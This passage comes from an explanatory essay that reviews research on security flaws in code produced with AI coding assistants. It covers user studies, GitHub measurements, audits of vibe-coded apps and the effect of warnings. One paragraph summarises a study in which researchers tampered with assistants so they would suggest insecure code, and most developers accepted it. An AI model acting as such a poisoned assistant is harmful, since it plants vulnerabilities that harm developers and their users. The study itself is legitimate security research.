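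The paper is more convincing on how the mistakes happened. In the file task, participants had to keep a program inside a folder called `/safedir`. One person got working code from the assistant, then asked it not to open files outside the folder. The assistant added a check that the path starts with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. But `/safedir/../etc/passwd` also starts with `/safedir`, and the two dots lead back out of the folder, as in the Node.js file server. The participant had thought about the danger, but the check looked right and would have rejected an ordinary test path such as `/etc/passwd`.

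Another participant received signing code that failed with an error because a line was missing. The participant used the error message to identify the library the code needed, added it, wrote tests, and submitted the solution when they passed. The signature worked, but the code was insecure. The participant had done a reasonable amount of checking, but had only checked whether the code worked.

### Confidence and prompts

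For every task, participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than those without it did, including four tasks where they had done worse. Within the assistant group, in every task, people with secure solutions trusted the assistant less, on average, than people with insecure ones. That consistency is more persuasive than the size of any one gap, because some of the averages come from very few people. In the file task, the average trust ratings were 1.5 for people with secure solutions and 4.0 for people with insecure ones, but only four people (12% of the group) had a secure solution. In the signing task, the average for secure solutions came from one person.

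Distrust may have led people to check the code, or people who knew more about security may have been both more suspicious and better at the tasks. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs directly, compared with 6.7% for those with experience. In the encryption task the figures were 22.4% and 9.2%, but the two groups hardly differed in the signing and file tasks.

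Participants sent an average of 4.6 requests per task, and only about 1% of all requests mentioned security or safety. About a third of requests closely resembled the assistant's previous output, because people often fed its code back to it and asked it to continue. Once the assistant had chosen a weak library, each new request contained that library, which made it harder to switch away from. By contrast, 87% of the secure solutions differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

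Some participants also changed the temperature, the randomness setting described earlier. It started at zero, so the assistant always gave its most probable answer. For encryption, 70% of the answers from people who kept that default were insecure, compared with 20% from people who changed it. A higher temperature might have helped them avoid a common but weak pattern. Perry and colleagues also suggest that people who adjust settings are more comfortable with programming tools and may write more secure code anyway.

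### A small effect in C

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found much less harm. Over two weeks, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, half of them with a completion tool based on an older and weaker Codex model. Both groups could use Google and Stack Overflow. Three researchers read every submission without knowing which group it came from.

The students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the others. The study was designed to test whether an increase larger than 10% could be ruled out. The team chose that limit because medical researchers often use it, and acknowledged that software security has no agreed limit. The result rules out a large increase, at least for this kind of task. It doesn't support the abstract's claim that assistants introduce no new security risks, because a smaller increase would have passed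 the same test.

Among students who had the assistant, 63% of the bugs were in code they wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted. To judge which code was safer, we would also need to know how much of the final code came from suggestions. The suggestions would be much buggier than the students' own lines if they made up a tenth of the code, but safer if they made up half.

One accepted suggestion shows why such bugs survive. The function had to write a shopping item's name, price and quantity into memory that another part of the program had reserved. The assistant suggested a single line that does this without checking the length, and a second-year student kept it unchanged. It passed all the basic tests because the test items had short names, but a long enough name would cause a buffer overflow. The maximum length was near the top of the file, where the student could have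 seen it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The programming language is part of the answer. Even in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, the C task was the one exception, where 21% of solutions in the assistant group were secure, compared with 14% in the other group. Sandoval (2026) argues in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that C programmers make so many mistakes on their own that a difference between the groups is hard to see, and that a web task, where injection and login flaws can occur, could reverse the result.

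But the two C results have different causes. Perry's participants never copied the assistant's output directly in the C task, partly because it kept answering in JavaScript or Go, so their result is weak evidence about whether its C code was safe. Sandoval's students did use the suggestions, which contained bugs, but the code that students wrote without help also contained bugs.

The type of tool probably matters too. A completion tool often fills in a line of code the developer is already writing, which leaves the overall design to the developer. A tool that responds to a written request can supply the whole solution, including the choice of library, and many mistakes in Perry's Python tasks began with that choice.

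*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of the two types of assistant. In the study, 30 professional developers completed three tasks with a ChatGPT-like tool, a completion tool, or neither. The researchers had tampered with both tools to make them suggest insecure code. With the ChatGPT-like tool, 70% to 100% of the solutions were vulnerable, depending on the task, and developers accepted the planted code in 70% to 90% of cases. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% of the solutions were vulnerable. The three groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the professionals clearly didn't reject most of the bad code.

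In the studies by Perry and Sandoval, the number of insecure solutions depends on both how often the assistant suggested insecure code (*p*) and how often people accepted it (*a*). Oh and colleagues held *p* constant by planting the flaws, so their 70% to 90% is close to a direct measurement of *a*.

The Codex models are obsolete, and today's assistants would do much better on some of Perry's tasks. The models in Veracode's recent tests, for example, usually avoided SQL injection, so a developer who accepts every suggestion will now get a safe database query more often than in 2022. This is an improvement in *p*, but it gives no reason to think that developers have become better at noticing the insecure suggestions that remain.

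### Engineers with a newer agent

In the more recent *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security between November 2025 and January 2026, and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's command-line agent. Participants chose between adding a feature, setting up a new project and fixing a bug. The task descriptions didn't mention security, but each task had security implications. The bug, for instance, mixed up users' files when several people uploaded at the same time.

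None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first request. Only two caught a security problem that the task description hadn't pointed out. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or said they were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Another passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14, rather than all of them, didn't mention security in their first request, but that figure may have been confused with this later result.

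One of the two was working on a feature that lets people update their profile. The agent's code read the user's identity from the request itself instead of from the record of who had logged in, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID number. The engineer saw this immediately, though she had only about two years of experience and several more senior participants missed critical issues.

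The other developer finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent named a way to overload the server that he hadn't thought of.

Two out of 14 isn't a reliable estimate of how often professionals catch flaws. The tasks differed, nobody worked without an assistant for comparison, and most participants had no more than four years of experience. One engineer said he was satisfied with the code for the study but wouldn't have been at work. But the interview had just reminded them all of security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

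The interviews suggest that lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. Several engineers named common vulnerabilities and said that assistants tend to neglect security, but then didn't mention security in their own requests. Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. This fits what participants described, though the study has no earlier observations of them for comparison. Naiakshina's students had behaved much the same way without an assistant. Of the 20 who received no instruction about security, only two tried to protect the passwords, and neither kept the protection in the final version.

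### What a developer can see before accepting

A forum reader and a chat user may both be careless, but the forum reader has more information for judging an answer. Stack Overflow shows a score, a date, the author's reputation and perhaps an objection in the comments. A chat assistant usually gives one answer, with no date and no record of how it worked for anyone else, and a weak answer can be as fluent as a strong one. The engineer who caught the profile flaw complained that AI tools sometimes described nonexistent parts of her project with complete confidence.

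Developers who move from a forum to a chat assistant no longer see scores, acceptance marks and dates. Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that they lose less of a security safeguard than it may seem, because these signals were mostly about whether the code worked and hardly separated secure answers from insecure ones.

The loss of competing answers is probably more serious. Naiakshina's students picked a stronger example than the obvious one whenever a page had it, and a reader who sees both MD5 and bcrypt on a page at least learns that there is a choice to make, which a single answer hides. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on a language model after seeing it give several conflicting answers.

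Seeing both kinds of answer doesn't always protect people, however. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with the forum's, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's. In a small user study, 12 programmers still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, largely because it was thorough and well written, and they overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The study counted errors of all kinds in a 2023 model, so these rates don't apply to security flaws in current assistants. It does show that people can mistake a well-written answer for a correct one. Participants still preferred the forum's answer most of the time, but they could see both answers, which a chat user normally can't.

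One advantage of chat over a forum page is that the developer can ask about the code. Jallow and colleagues found that a warning on the forum could come years after a developer had copied the flaw. The engineer who asked his agent about remaining concerns got an answer at once. But the developers who would benefit most from asking are those who don't suspect a problem, so they are unlikely to ask.

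With an agent, a developer may never look at the snippet. The agent writes it, runs the tests and presents a finished change that may cover many files. Some of Bappy's engineers found ways to slow this down. One insisted on approving each edit separately, and another took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. If nobody reads the change, the only remaining check before review is the agent's own. That check may be better than a hurried reader's, as when Fable 5.1 read Home Assistant's code and noticed that static files skip the login. But if the agent relies on the project's tests, it will miss flaws they don't expose, like the one in the student's shopping-list code, which passed every test because no item had a long name.

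## How much insecure assistant code reaches released software?

Nobody has measured what share of released software contains insecure code from an assistant. Researchers have found plenty of such code in public projects, on working websites and in published vulnerability reports. But they could only examine code that showed some sign of an assistant's involvement, and a lot of assistant code shows none.

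### Recognising assistant code

Fischer and colleagues found security-related forum code in 15.4% of Android apps by comparing the apps' code with the original forum snippets. An assistant writes new code for each request, so researchers have no fixed original to compare with and have to look for other traces.

Some developers leave a comment such as "written with ChatGPT". These comments are fairly good evidence that an assistant was used, but the developers who leave them may not be typical. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, suspect that such comments are more common in teaching material, beginners' code and unusually well-documented projects. The comments also rarely show where the assistant's code ends.

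Some agents label their commits, for instance by naming Claude as a co-author. The label covers the whole commit, including any lines the developer changed by hand, and many commits have no label. *Between the Commits* (2026) found no commits attributed to AI in 57.1% of 205 projects with recorded agent sessions. Other projects contain a file of instructions for agents, but as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out, this only suggests that the project uses agents. It doesn't prove that an agent wrote the lines that matter for security.

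A detector estimates from the code's style whether a model wrote it. It can find unlabelled AI-generated code, but it will also misclassify some human-written code as AI-generated. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* describes its sample only as "likely AI-generated".

Comments and labels don't identify code that a developer pastes from a chat window without saying so. Such pasting is the closest equivalent to copying a forum answer.

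### Files that credit an assistant

For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". After removing programming exercises by hand, they had 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 from Copilot and the rest from two similar tools. Developers had credited the tool in a comment in 335 of the files, and the other 398 came from projects they described as written entirely by the tool.

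The team ran two static analysis tools on each file, then checked the warnings by hand and discarded any that were false or concerned code the assistant hadn't written. They found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files.

Not all of these weaknesses would help an attacker. The most common type, poor random numbers, accounted for 114 of the 628 findings. These are usually harmless in a game, and games made up 16% of the Python files. The findings also include 14 function calls with the wrong number of arguments and 7 pieces of dead code. Most of the projects were small and little known, so some of the code may never have had users.

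Schreiber and Tippe ran a larger search in February 2024. They narrowed 82,413 results to 7,117 files they could analyse, more than 90% of them from ChatGPT. CodeQL found a weakness with a CWE number in 861 files (12.1%), less than half the rate that Fu and colleagues found. The difference remains when we compare only files from Copilot.

| Language | Fu and colleagues (mostly Copilot) | Schreiber and Tippe, Copilot | Schreiber and Tippe, ChatGPT |
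|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 29.5% | 18.5% | 16.2% |
| JavaScript | 24.2% | 9.0% | 8.7% |

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Fu and colleagues used a second tool on every file, which can only add findings, and more than half of their files came from projects credited entirely to an assistant. Chance may also contribute, because the 9.0% for Copilot's JavaScript represents only eight files.

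Schreiber and Tippe also treated all the code below the comment as the assistant's work. The first flaw was typically 43 lines below the comment, so a person may have written some of the flawed code. They report that Copilot's Python code had far fewer weaknesses per line than ChatGPT's, but their own totals show the reverse, with one weakness per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT.

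Neither team checked human code from the same projects, so these rates don't show whether the assistants made the projects less secure.

### What labelled commits add and remove

Comparing a file before and after a commit can separate the flaws an assistant added from older ones. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, did this for 302,579 commits labelled as the work of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, so they were better-known projects than most of those in the Copilot study. The team ran Semgrep on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted a security issue as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

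The study found 22,687 new security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the labelled commits. This rate isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates for whole files, because a commit may change only a few lines. With an average of 48 labelled commits each, about a quarter of the projects (1,643) received at least one new security issue.

The largest group, with 8,677 issues, was possible path traversal through `path.join` or a similar function. The flaw in the Node.js file server that Akhoundali and colleagues traced also involves `path.join`. Many of the 8,677 findings may be harmless because no visitor controls the path, so they don't establish that assistants are spreading the old flaw on a large scale. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues of all kinds by hand and judged about 86% of them real, but only 4.7% of the issues in the full dataset concerned security, so the check provides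 little evidence about the path traversal findings.

The labelled commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they removed. That may be no worse than what people do, since a growing project gains more code than it loses and so tends to gain more flaws than it loses. The study has no human commits for comparison.

### Applications that an agent wrote almost entirely

In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary words and lets an agent build it, often without reading the code. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions. They kept a project only if an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications. Nearly all were web applications,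 of which 984 were online.

The team randomly chose 200 of those 984 and had two AI agents audit each one twice, with different security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, which the team reduced to 2,125 possible flaws by merging duplicates. Another agent examined whether each flaw could be exploited and tried harmless tests on the live site, after which 1,287 flaws remained. Two researchers then reviewed these independently and confirmed 1,186.

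Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability, and the team rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, affected 64% of the applications. Injection affected 54%, and faulty login or identity checks affected 51.5%.

In one application, the login code found the user's account by email address and logged the visitor in without checking the password. The code included a comment to add that check later. In another, the agent wrote a check for a valid access key and applied it to a new part of the program, but left 11 older functions open to anyone.

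This is the strongest evidence that insecure assistant code reaches the public, because the applications were online and people had checked that the flaws were exploitable. But the 91% can't be compared with the rates for single files. A single flaw was enough for a project to count as vulnerable, which is more likely in a long program, and the median project in the wider collection had more than 8,000 lines of code. The audit was also much more thorough than a scan with a single static analysis tool. The team found 0.41 vulnerabilities per thousand lines.

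Deng and colleagues didn't audit similar applications written by people, so they can't say whether an amateur's hand-written website would have been more secure. But many of these applications may not have been built at all without an agent. A forum answer could help someone who was already programming, while an agent lets people with little experience publish a working site. This raises *T*, the number of security-relevant tasks in the earlier formula.

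Xint's study of vibe coding found a different mix of flaws. According to SecurityWeek, injection flaws were almost absent, and flaws that let one user open another's records by changing an ID number were far less common than expected. Xint credits improvements by the AI companies. Deng's applications were already online, so older models may have written many of them, which could explain part of the difference.

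### Vulnerabilities traced back to an assistant

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks publicly reported and fixed software flaws that it can trace to AI tools. Its dashboard listed 78 from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity.

Vibe Security Radar starts from the fix for a vulnerability and uses the version history to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It then checks that commit for signs of 40 AI coding tools, according to its methods page. If it finds one, a language model judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

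The project scanned 46,831 security advisories, but only 24% had a fix to trace. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the traceable ones. That figure leaves out every case where an assistant left no sign of its use, so it doesn't estimate how many vulnerabilities come from AI. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, project researcher Hanqing Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. It seems to be heavily vibe-coded, but someone has removed most of the AI labels, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

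Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times the count, or roughly 390 to 780 cases. OpenClaw may be far from typical, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess. The project's code page, also by Georgia Tech SSLab, calls the count "a strict lower bound". That is slightly too strong because, according to the methods page, the language model can also wrongly attribute a case to an assistant.

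The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The rise could have come from assistants writing more insecure code, more developers using tools that label their commits, or more people searching for flaws. The count also lags behind the code, since someone has to find and fix a flaw before it is counted. Most flaws in small private websites, such as those Deng and colleagues audited, will probably never be counted.

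### When more code outweighs safer code

A simpler version of the earlier formula shows how much extra code would cancel out the benefit of safer suggestions. If *d* is the reduction in flaws per piece of accepted code, and *V* is the new amount of accepted code divided by the old amount, then

$$\frac{\text{flaws now}}{\text{flaws before}} = V(1-d)$$

The total number of flaws rises once *V* exceeds 1/(1 − *d*). In the Java comparison by Hamer and colleagues, ChatGPT's code had 18% fewer flaws than the forum's. At that rate, the total rises once developers accept more than about 1.22 times as much code (1/0.82). If they accept twice as much, there are 1.64 times as many flaws.

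*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a policy of using AI tools to double its merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). By April 2026, each developer was merging 2.09 times as many as before the policy.

More code doesn't necessarily mean a matching increase in released software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), they found that agents led to 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) gives their results as up to 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases. The two accounts may use different measures or different versions of the paper.

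The result of the calculation depends heavily on which of these figures we use for *V*.

| Measure of volume | *V* | Flaws compared with before, if *d* is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Releases, according to Hyrax | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Releases, according to MIT Sloan | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Merged pull requests per developer at one company | 2.09 | 1.71 |
| Coding activity, according to MIT Sloan (upper end) | 2.80 | 2.30 |
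| Lines of code with agents, according to Hyrax | 8.41 | 6.90 |

These results are only an illustration, because the inputs come from different settings. The 18% comes from a 2023 model answering Java questions and could be due to chance. The volume figures are from later years and include code that people wrote themselves. If assistants instead halved the number of flaws per piece of code, the total would rise only if the amount of code more than doubled.

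The most useful figure would be the amount of accepted code that reaches users, but none of these studies reports it. Counting releases probably understates the volume, because each release may contain more code than before, while counting lines probably overstates it by including code that is never released and so can't harm users.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of flaws as before. According to Daniel Vaughan (2026), the load on each reviewer roughly doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, and automated review overtook human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. This is reassuring about code that breaks, but weak evidence about security flaws, which seldom cause a visible problem.

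### The same flaw in many programs

One empty TrustManager accounted for most of the insecure matches in the Android study. Similarly, one insecure pattern could account for much of the insecure code an assistant produces if many people ask the same model for the same kind of program.

The clearest example comes from applications built with Lovable. Some had insufficient row-level security, the database rules that specify which rows each user may read, so an attacker could read other people's data without logging in. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-48757, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the newsletter Vibe Code Directory, researchers found the same flaw in 170 of 1,645 Lovable applications, or about 10%, in March 2025.

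Secret keys could cause the same problem. A website often signs a user's login token with a key that only the server should have, so anyone who knows the key can forge a token and log in as someone else. When a model writes such a key into its code, it is likely to produce probable text rather than a random string, so two unrelated developers could end up with the same key, or with keys that an attacker can guess. Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* warns that such keys often follow predictable patterns that attackers can exploit at scale. But Infinum tested only three applications, too few to show how many real websites have this flaw.

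Larger samples show that certain types of flaw are common. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher had several models generate more than 20,000 applications and found that security had improved overall but several types of weakness were still very common. These were test applications, and programs that one person requests may be more alike than programs that thousands of people request for their own purposes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 Semgrep findings in 675 pull requests, with a few types of weakness making up most of them. The most common was inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can use to overload a program. In the Copilot study by Fu and colleagues, by contrast, the findings covered 43 types, and the most common made up only 18%.

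A shared type of flaw is much less useful to an attacker than a shared key or a shared piece of code. Two programs can both be open to SQL injection but need quite different attacks. So far, there is good evidence that assistants repeat types of flaw, but the evidence that they put identical flaws into many released programs comes mostly from Lovable.

Stack Overflow had no way to find the apps that had copied an answer, but a service that builds and hosts applications could check every application it hosts for a known flaw and alert the owners.

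### Flaws that outlast the model

A better model improves only future suggestions, and code that developers have already released stays as it is.

Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked GPT-5.6 Terra for the same feature three times. The flaw came back in 54 of 210 runs (26%), and in 55 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. In this experiment, the newer models usually avoided flaws that were still present in the audited applications.

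Part of this improvement is probably luck. The researchers selected cases where an agent had made a mistake, and the same agent might not have repeated it on a second try. In 22% of the combinations of task and settings they tested, three identical runs didn't all give the same result.

Better models also don't reach every developer at once, because people choose among several models. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 security-related Python tasks. Static analysis found an average of 0.82 problems per task in first drafts from Opus 4.8 and 2.03 in first drafts from the smaller Haiku 4.5. A team that picks a smaller model to save money may therefore get code with more flaws than the best available model would write.

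Liu and colleagues followed 464,900 issues of all kinds from AI-labelled commits, and 22.7% were still in the latest version of their project. The rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones would have survived. It seems more likely that developers remove most issues early and leave the rest alone, although the older and newer issues may come from different projects. The total number of surviving issues grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

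That survival rate is much lower than the 88% for the flawed C++ files that Verdi and colleagues checked, but most of the issues in the newer study were minor faults, such as unused variables, that programming tools point out and developers can delete in seconds. Liu and colleagues don't give a separate survival rate for security issues. Among their examples, a possible SQL injection in a Microsoft project lasted several weeks, and a web request without a time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever, was still there more than a year after Devin added it.

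Developers may look at assistant code more often after release than they did at pasted snippets. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found that commits involving AI needed more follow-up changes than human ones. Each change gives developers another chance to notice a flaw, but more changes may also mean that the original code needed more repair.

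Vibe-coded applications may get much less attention. In half of the projects Deng and colleagues collected, the first and last commits were no more than about eight days apart. Some were probably still active when collected, but an owner who has stopped working on an application is unlikely to fix its flaws, even if a newer model could do it in minutes.

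## Do warnings about insecure code still work?

In one experiment, most developers fixed a flaw when they saw a clear warning. Many developers who copied forum answers never saw one, because warnings were usually comments on a page they had already left. An assistant could warn every developer while they are still writing the code, but models from early 2024 mostly answered the question without mentioning the flaw.

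### Where a warning can appear

On Stack Overflow, a warning is usually a comment under an answer. Jallow and colleagues found that these warnings often appear only years after a developer has copied the code. Readers who see a warning may not believe it, as happened with the Node.js file server.

Other warnings appear where the code ends up, rather than on the page it came from. A plugin can mark an insecure line in the developer's editor, a library can print a message when a program misuses it, and a site that hosts projects can scan them and alert the owners. *Listen to Developers* (2020) criticises the earlier designs for relying on experts' opinions and on research into warnings for ordinary computer users, without considering what developers wanted.

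### A warning built into a library

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) added warnings to PyCrypto, a Python encryption library. If a program uses RC4, an old and weak cipher, the modified library prints a red message in the developer's console. The message identifies RC4 as the problem, gives the file and line number, and warns that the data may leak. It then provides a replacement line using AES, a secure cipher, instructions for switching the warning off, and links to further reading.

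The team recruited 53 Python developers, mostly through GitHub, and asked them to create and store an encryption key and to encrypt some text. About half used the library changed to show the warning, and the rest used the ordinary version. The warning appeared in 11 cases, and in 8 of them (73%) the developer made the code secure. In the other group, 22 solutions had a flaw that would have triggered the warning, and only one ended up secure. The numbers are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

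The developer used the suggested code unchanged in only three of the eight successful cases. In the other five, they switched to AES but chose a different mode from the one in the message. At least two of them seem to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run.

The 73% is probably too high for everyday work. The instructions described users whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, which encouraged participants to think about security. None of them had seen the warning before, so the experiment can't show whether developers would still read it after seeing it many times. Another five people quit the study after triggering a warning. If each of them left one flaw unfixed, the success rate would fall to 8 out of 16, or 50%.

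The warning also appeared in only 11 of the 22 insecure cases in its group, partly because the team hadn't written warnings for every kind of mistake. Although it usually worked when it appeared, it led to a fix in little more than a third of the insecure cases.

A library can't determine what a program is for. In their warning about MD5, Gorski and colleagues recommend SHA-512, which is a sensible replacement in many programs but a poor way to store passwords because, like MD5, it is fast to compute. The warning would probably seem like a false alarm to someone who uses MD5 only to find duplicate photographs, though the researchers argue that their warnings produce none, since a weak method is weak even when a developer chooses it on purpose.

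### Alerts for whole projects

GitHub has tried warnings on a far larger scale. In *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub*, Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags (2023) studied how three interventions affected 51,097 projects. Fischer also led the Android study. There was no comparison group, so the team used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without each intervention. For the first two interventions, they based the estimate on the earlier trend and on changes to libraries with no known flaws.

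| Measure | Introduced | What the developer has to do | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about vulnerable libraries | November 2017 | Install a fixed version | 149% more updates |
| Automated updates | May 2019 | Approve a change that GitHub has prepared | A further 32% more updates |
| Code scanning | September 2020 | Write a fix | 2% fewer cross-site scripting flaws in JavaScript, no significant effect on input checks in Python |

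The first result is fairly convincing. Developers made 2,806 updates after the alerts began, compared with the 1,126 the model predicted without them. The uncertainty range for the increase is wide, from 55% to 243%, but entirely above zero.

The evidence for automated updates is weaker than the paper suggests. Developers made 138 updates a month, compared with a predicted 105, but the uncertainty range runs from 34% fewer than predicted to 97% more. That range includes the possibility of no effect, although the paper reports a p-value of 0.001.

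The 149% and the 2% are also on different scales. The first counts how often developers fixed something, and the second counts how many flaws were left. Suppose projects have 100 flaws and would normally fix one of them, leaving 99. If scanning leaves 97 instead, the number of remaining flaws has fallen by only 2%, but the number of fixes has tripled. The true difference between the two measures could therefore be much smaller than it looks. (The paper also describes the 2% as an increase in patched flaws, but the team counted the flaws that remained.)

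There are still good reasons to expect more from the library alerts than from scanning. The library alerts were on by default, while developers had to switch scanning on, and only 10 projects in a random sample of 40,000 had it on. According to GitHub's *How security alerts are keeping your code safer*, there was also almost always a patched version of the library to recommend. A scanning alert shows the flawed line, its severity and some advice on fixing it, but the developer still has to change their own code without breaking it.

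The alerts that worked best only check the versions of a project's libraries, so they can't find flaws in a pasted snippet or a function an assistant writes. They can help when an assistant specifies an old, vulnerable version of a library, as most of the models in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* often did. Only code scanning might catch flaws such as an MD5 line or an empty TrustManager.

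The alerts didn't teach developers much either. Developers added 264 vulnerable library versions a month, about 13% fewer than the predicted 304. Fischer and colleagues think developers relied on the next alert instead of remembering the last one. The extra updates didn't seem to cause much trouble, since developers didn't undo updates more often than before.

### When an assistant recommends MD5

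Developers who use an assistant weigh warnings against code that seems written for their own project, rather than code a stranger posted on a forum. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5.

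The team tested prompts about security, warnings about the insecure suggestion, and password guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and NIST, the American standards agency. These measures made participants more aware of security. But 32% of those warned about the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure and often said they were confident in their choice.

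That is close to the result of the library experiment, where developers left the code insecure in 3 of 11 cases (27%). It is much lower than the 70% to 90% of cases in which the professionals studied by Oh and colleagues, who saw no warning, accepted planted code from a similar assistant. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the groups were small, with only 19 people each if the four conditions had equal numbers. Even so, the results suggest that warnings still help when the code comes from an assistant, but that a substantial minority of developers will accept the flaw anyway.

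The mistaken confidence is more worrying than the rate. A developer who knowingly ignores a warning may come back to the problem later, but one who thinks the code is safe has no reason to. In the PyCrypto encryption task, by contrast, everyone who saw the warning judged correctly whether their own solution was secure, including those who left it insecure. There were only seven of them, so this may be luck. But that warning named the weak method and the exact line, so it was hard to misunderstand.

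Yardim and colleagues recommend that assistants mark their own insecure suggestions and warn developers who ask for something insecure. When some participants in their password study rejected a solution that needed an extra library, the assistant offered a less secure one. A warning at that point would have informed them that the new solution was less secure.

### Can the assistant replace the commenter?

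An assistant can give such a warning only if it notices the problem. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give these warnings without being asked. They collected 300 Stack Overflow questions that didn't mention security but included Python or JavaScript code with a flaw that CodeQL could detect. They gave each question to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 and read all 900 answers.

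One developer asked why `%0A` appeared at the end of each web address in a file. The code also contained `verify=False`, which switches off the certificate check on encrypted connections, much like the empty TrustManager on Android. All three models explained how to remove the stray text, but none mentioned the certificate check.

For half of the questions, a forum user had pointed out a security problem. For the other half nobody had, and the researchers also rewrote that code, for example by renaming variables, to make the models less likely to recognise it. The table shows how often each model warned about the flaw.

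| Model | Forum members had warned | Forum members had not warned | Break-even forum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | 28% | 13% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is a way to compare the models with the forum. Let $w$ be the share of all insecure questions that get a warning on the forum. If a model warns about a share $m_1$ of those questions and a share $m_0$ of the rest, it gives more warnings than the forum when

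$$w < \frac{m_0}{1 - m_1 + m_0}$$

GPT-4 Turbo would therefore give more warnings than the forum if fewer than about 22% of insecure questions got one there. The true forum rate isn't known. Chen and colleagues found 32 nearly identical answers whose code accepts any certificate, and 7 of them (also 22%) had a warning in the text or comments. But that figure covers only one flaw, and it counts answers rather than questions. These models were plausibly no worse than the forum at giving warnings, but mainly because forum members rarely gave them.

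Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the first half because they had learned from the forum's warnings. That may be right, but the rewritten code in the other half was also harder to read and contained a wider variety of flaws. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

When a model did give a warning, it was usually more informative than a forum member's. The cause of the flaw was included in 91% to 95% of the models' warnings, compared with 82% of forum warnings. The models' warnings also more often included a possible attack and a fix. Many forum warnings were brief comments. A model's warning also arrives with the answer, before the developer has used the code.

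The models warned about passwords or keys written into the code in about 30% of cases, but almost never about path traversal. The sample had few path traversals, so the evidence on them is weak, but it fits the earlier finding that models overlook threats the request doesn't mention.

Models' comments about security are sometimes too vague to count as warnings. The same team searched 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared publicly up to October 2023 and found 102 technical ones that discussed security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, but mostly in general terms, such as advice to keep users' privacy and security in mind. The user followed up in only 14.

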